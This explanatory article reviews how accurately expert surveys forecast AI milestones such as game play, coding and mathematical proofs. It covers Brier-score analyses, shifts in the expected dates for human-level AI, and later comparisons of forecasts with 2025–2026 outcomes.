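The StarCraft milestone required a program that beats the best human players of StarCraft II at least half the time, given a video of the screen. The median forecast was a 50% chance of this by mid-2021. In April 2020 Grace thought AI was close to meeting the milestone. DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached the game's top league in 2019, but it didn't work from video and couldn't reliably beat the very best players. In February 2023 Levermore marked the milestone as not met.

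The experts did worse on Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best human players on new levels within four years, and a 90% chance within six. Levermore also marked this milestone false, well after both dates. But the survey asked what a lab could do if it chose to, and probably no well-funded lab had tried, so the forecast may be less wrong than it looks.

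The poker forecast was almost exactly right if judged by the median answer, which was that AI would win the World Series of Poker in three years. In July 2019, three years after the survey, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, which beat top professionals at Texas hold 'em. Zhang and colleagues called the result about two years early because their method of combining the answers, which also produced the very late date for Atari, gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by mid-2021.

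### Two counts with one milestone in common

Zhang and colleagues counted two milestones reached by January 2022, Atari and poker, against about four expected. The researchers surveyed in 2019 expected 1.65 milestones from their own list by then (95% interval 0 to 4), and one was reached. Neither shortfall is statistically significant, but neither count suggests that AI was progressing faster than forecast.

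Thirteen months later, Levermore counted ten milestones reached, against about nine expected. Poker is the only milestone on both lists, since he rejected Atari. ChatGPT came out between the two counts, but much of the difference between them comes from different standards. For instance, Levermore credited AI with writing simple Python programs, which OpenAI's Codex could already do in 2021. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that some milestones they hadn't counted might already be feasible. Levermore's 90% interval for the number reached was 7 to 15.

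He also gave the median forecasts a Brier score, the same measure of average squared error on which Brundage's 2017 forecasts got 0.22. They scored 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. To allow labs the year of work in the survey's definition, he used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, and he rounded each to 10%, 50% or 90%. His table of verdicts then gives

$$\frac{6\times 0.81 + 7\times 0.25 + 19\times 0.01}{32} \approx 0.21$$

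AI had achieved six of the tasks with a 10% forecast. Each adds a penalty of 0.81, and together they account for over 70% of the total. Besides the Python task, they were transcribing speech, building a 3D scene from a short video, explaining a program's moves in a game, and two kinds of question answering. Each of the seven forecasts of 50% adds 0.25 whether or not AI achieved the task, so disputes about those tasks don't affect the score.

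Disputes about the 10% tasks affect the score a lot. Marking Atari true replaces a penalty of 0.01 with one of 0.81 and raises the score to 0.24. A second such change would raise it to 0.26, worse than constant guesses of 50%. The milestone on high-school history essays is a good candidate, because soon after Levermore's cut-off the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine could write essays good enough to count. Under the Python question, the system was to get only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, but Codex had trained on a great deal of existing code. Marking Python false, and leaving the other verdicts alone, would improve the score to 0.19.

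Levermore then tested whether the experts' dates were generally too late or too early. The score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (his post gives both figures) when he made every wait 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 when he made every wait 1.5 times shorter. But because the forecasts are rounded, a small shift in a date can turn a 10% forecast into a 50% one. If one instead draws straight lines between the median answers, the experts' own dates still score best, but only slightly, at about 0.22 compared with 0.23 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones.

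He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, and the score rose to 0.31. That was a single random shuffle, but the result suggests that in early 2023 the experts had a fair idea of which tasks would come first.

### Past the ten-year mark

Mid-2026 was ten years after the survey, and it was the date most often given for a 50% chance of reaching an individual milestone. Adding up the median probabilities for that date gives a rough estimate of how many of the 32 milestones the experts expected by then. The total is about 18 for respondents asked the fixed-probabilities question and about 13 for those asked the fixed-years question. If the true number is 15 or 16, AI progress was slower than the first group expected and faster than the second did.

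The clearest surprise is in mathematics. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Benjamin Todd (2026) compares these results with forecasters' expectations in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

The forecasts below are the medians from AI Impacts.

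| Milestone | Even odds by | Chance by 2026 (fixed-years question) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | reached in 2019 |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2020 | 90% | not shown by February 2023 |
| Beat the best at StarCraft II | 2021 | 70% | not shown by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | late 2021 | 55% | not shown by February 2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | reached about 2023 |
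| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 50% | reached by February 2023 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km, with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 30% | not shown by February 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | almost certainly feasible by September 2026 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 5% | mostly reached by October 2026 |

The verdicts on the physical tasks date from 2023, nearly four years ago. The laundry task was already late by then. But the experts had given the robot race a 50% chance of being achieved by a date that was still more than three years away, so the verdict that it hadn't been achieved doesn't count against their forecast.

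The theorem milestone required a system that "routinely and autonomously" proves theorems good enough for top journals, including coming up with the theorems. Solving hundreds of open problems meets the requirement for proofs about 40 years before the date by which respondents gave the milestone a 50% chance. Solving them is weaker evidence that AI can decide what is worth proving, since mathematicians had already posed those problems.

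The Putnam is a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and its questions have known solutions. By September 2026, AI had also scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. A lab with a system that good could surely have matched the best Putnam entrants within a year, whether or not it entered the contest.

These results make the experts' predicted order of milestones look less accurate than it did in 2023. The median dates put laundry folding about 44 years before publishable theorems. If Levermore was right that no robot could do the laundry in February 2023, the real gap is less than four years, and the theorems may have come first. AI is now ahead of the forecasts in mathematics too, by a far larger margin than Levermore found in text and coding.

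### The moving date for machines that do everything

Grace ran the survey again in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Repeating the questions makes the surveys easier to compare, but respondents may be forecasting milestones that AI has already reached. In 2022 the median researcher still expected AI to need some years to do many tasks that Levermore judged it could already do. Some respondents may have read the questions more strictly than he did, and others were probably out of date on parts of AI outside their own work.

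Grace and colleagues report that researchers in the 2016 survey collectively gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the definition of high-level machine intelligence a very high bar because it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks.

The forecast date moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, after moving only one year earlier in the previous six. AI Impacts called the fourteen months between the surveys "eventful", and they included the release of ChatGPT. The sample also changed, from about 700 people at two conferences to 2,778 across six venues, so part of the shift may reflect who answered. Still, although the collective forecast had looked steady since 2016, it was never a precise estimate if it could move so far in so short a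 time.

The 2024 survey asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports a median estimate of about 2054. AI seems to have done this less than two years after the researchers answered.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Experts other than conference authors made the same mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, estimated a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI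 critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. By his account, the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but reading their six-month predictions as six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

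Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a milder result when it reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The forecasts came from a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
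| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were close overall, with one clear overestimate and two clear underestimates. The contrast with Todd's record is sharpest on FrontierMath, where he forecast 32% by the end of 2026. He made that forecast after joining the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025, as the AI Digest's forecasters had expected, and 94% nine months later.

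The AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were among the people least likely to underestimate AI. Their forecasts covered only about a year. Todd reviewed a wider range of forecasters and a later period. He said his own early misses came partly from being unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He had often forecast a rate of progress between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued.

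Forecasters in both reviews set revenue too low. The AI Digest's group expected about half of what the three companies earned. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Public concern, however, rose much less than the AI Digest's respondents expected, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

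Todd's low ranking of superforecasters also seems to conflict with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But the tournament's subjects included climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and those questions resolved before most of the progress Todd reviewed. Superforecasters could easily have matched the experts across all these subjects and then fallen behind on AI in 2026.

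Todd's review is also less systematic than a tournament. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them depended on the same acceleration, so a long list of misses in one direction may mostly reflect one shared mistake.

### From near-term tasks to distant dates

Zhang and colleagues tested whether researchers who expected milestones to come early also expected human-level AI to come early. They found no statistically significant correlation in their 2019 sample. Each person forecast three milestones, and each milestone received an average of 36.5 forecasts, so the test was fairly weak and could have missed a modest correlation. But if the two kinds of forecast really are unrelated, knowing who was right about Atari wouldn't help anyone decide whose date for human-level AI to believe.

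The group averages show the same pattern. Between 2016 and 2019, the even-odds date moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys. The date for writing a bestseller moved almost 25 years earlier, and the date for the Putnam moved 29 years earlier. Yet the date for human-level AI moved later, from 2058 to 2060, even though the 2019 survey used an easier definition that covered almost all economically relevant tasks instead of every task. Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, with the original definition each time, the collective date moved from 2062 to 2076. Chance could explain a shift that size in so small a group.

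Those comparisons show whether beliefs move together, but not whether people who are accurate about the near future are also accurate about the distant future. Levermore cited some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, but had found no evidence either way on whether it carries over from short horizons to long ones. Zhang and colleagues planned to wait until more milestones had resolved, then compare researchers' accuracy on them with the dates those researchers gave for human-level AI. That comparison would show only which long-range views the better short-range forecasters held, and those views could still be wrong.

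Epoch AI made a similar comparison over a single year. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

A year of benchmark results may not show which camp is right, because the two partly disagree about what benchmarks measure. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has publicly argued that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI contrasted him with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027* and whose median date was around 2031. Someone can expect test scores to climb quickly, as Lifland does, and still share Erdil's long timeline if they doubt that high scores bring machines much closer to doing every job.
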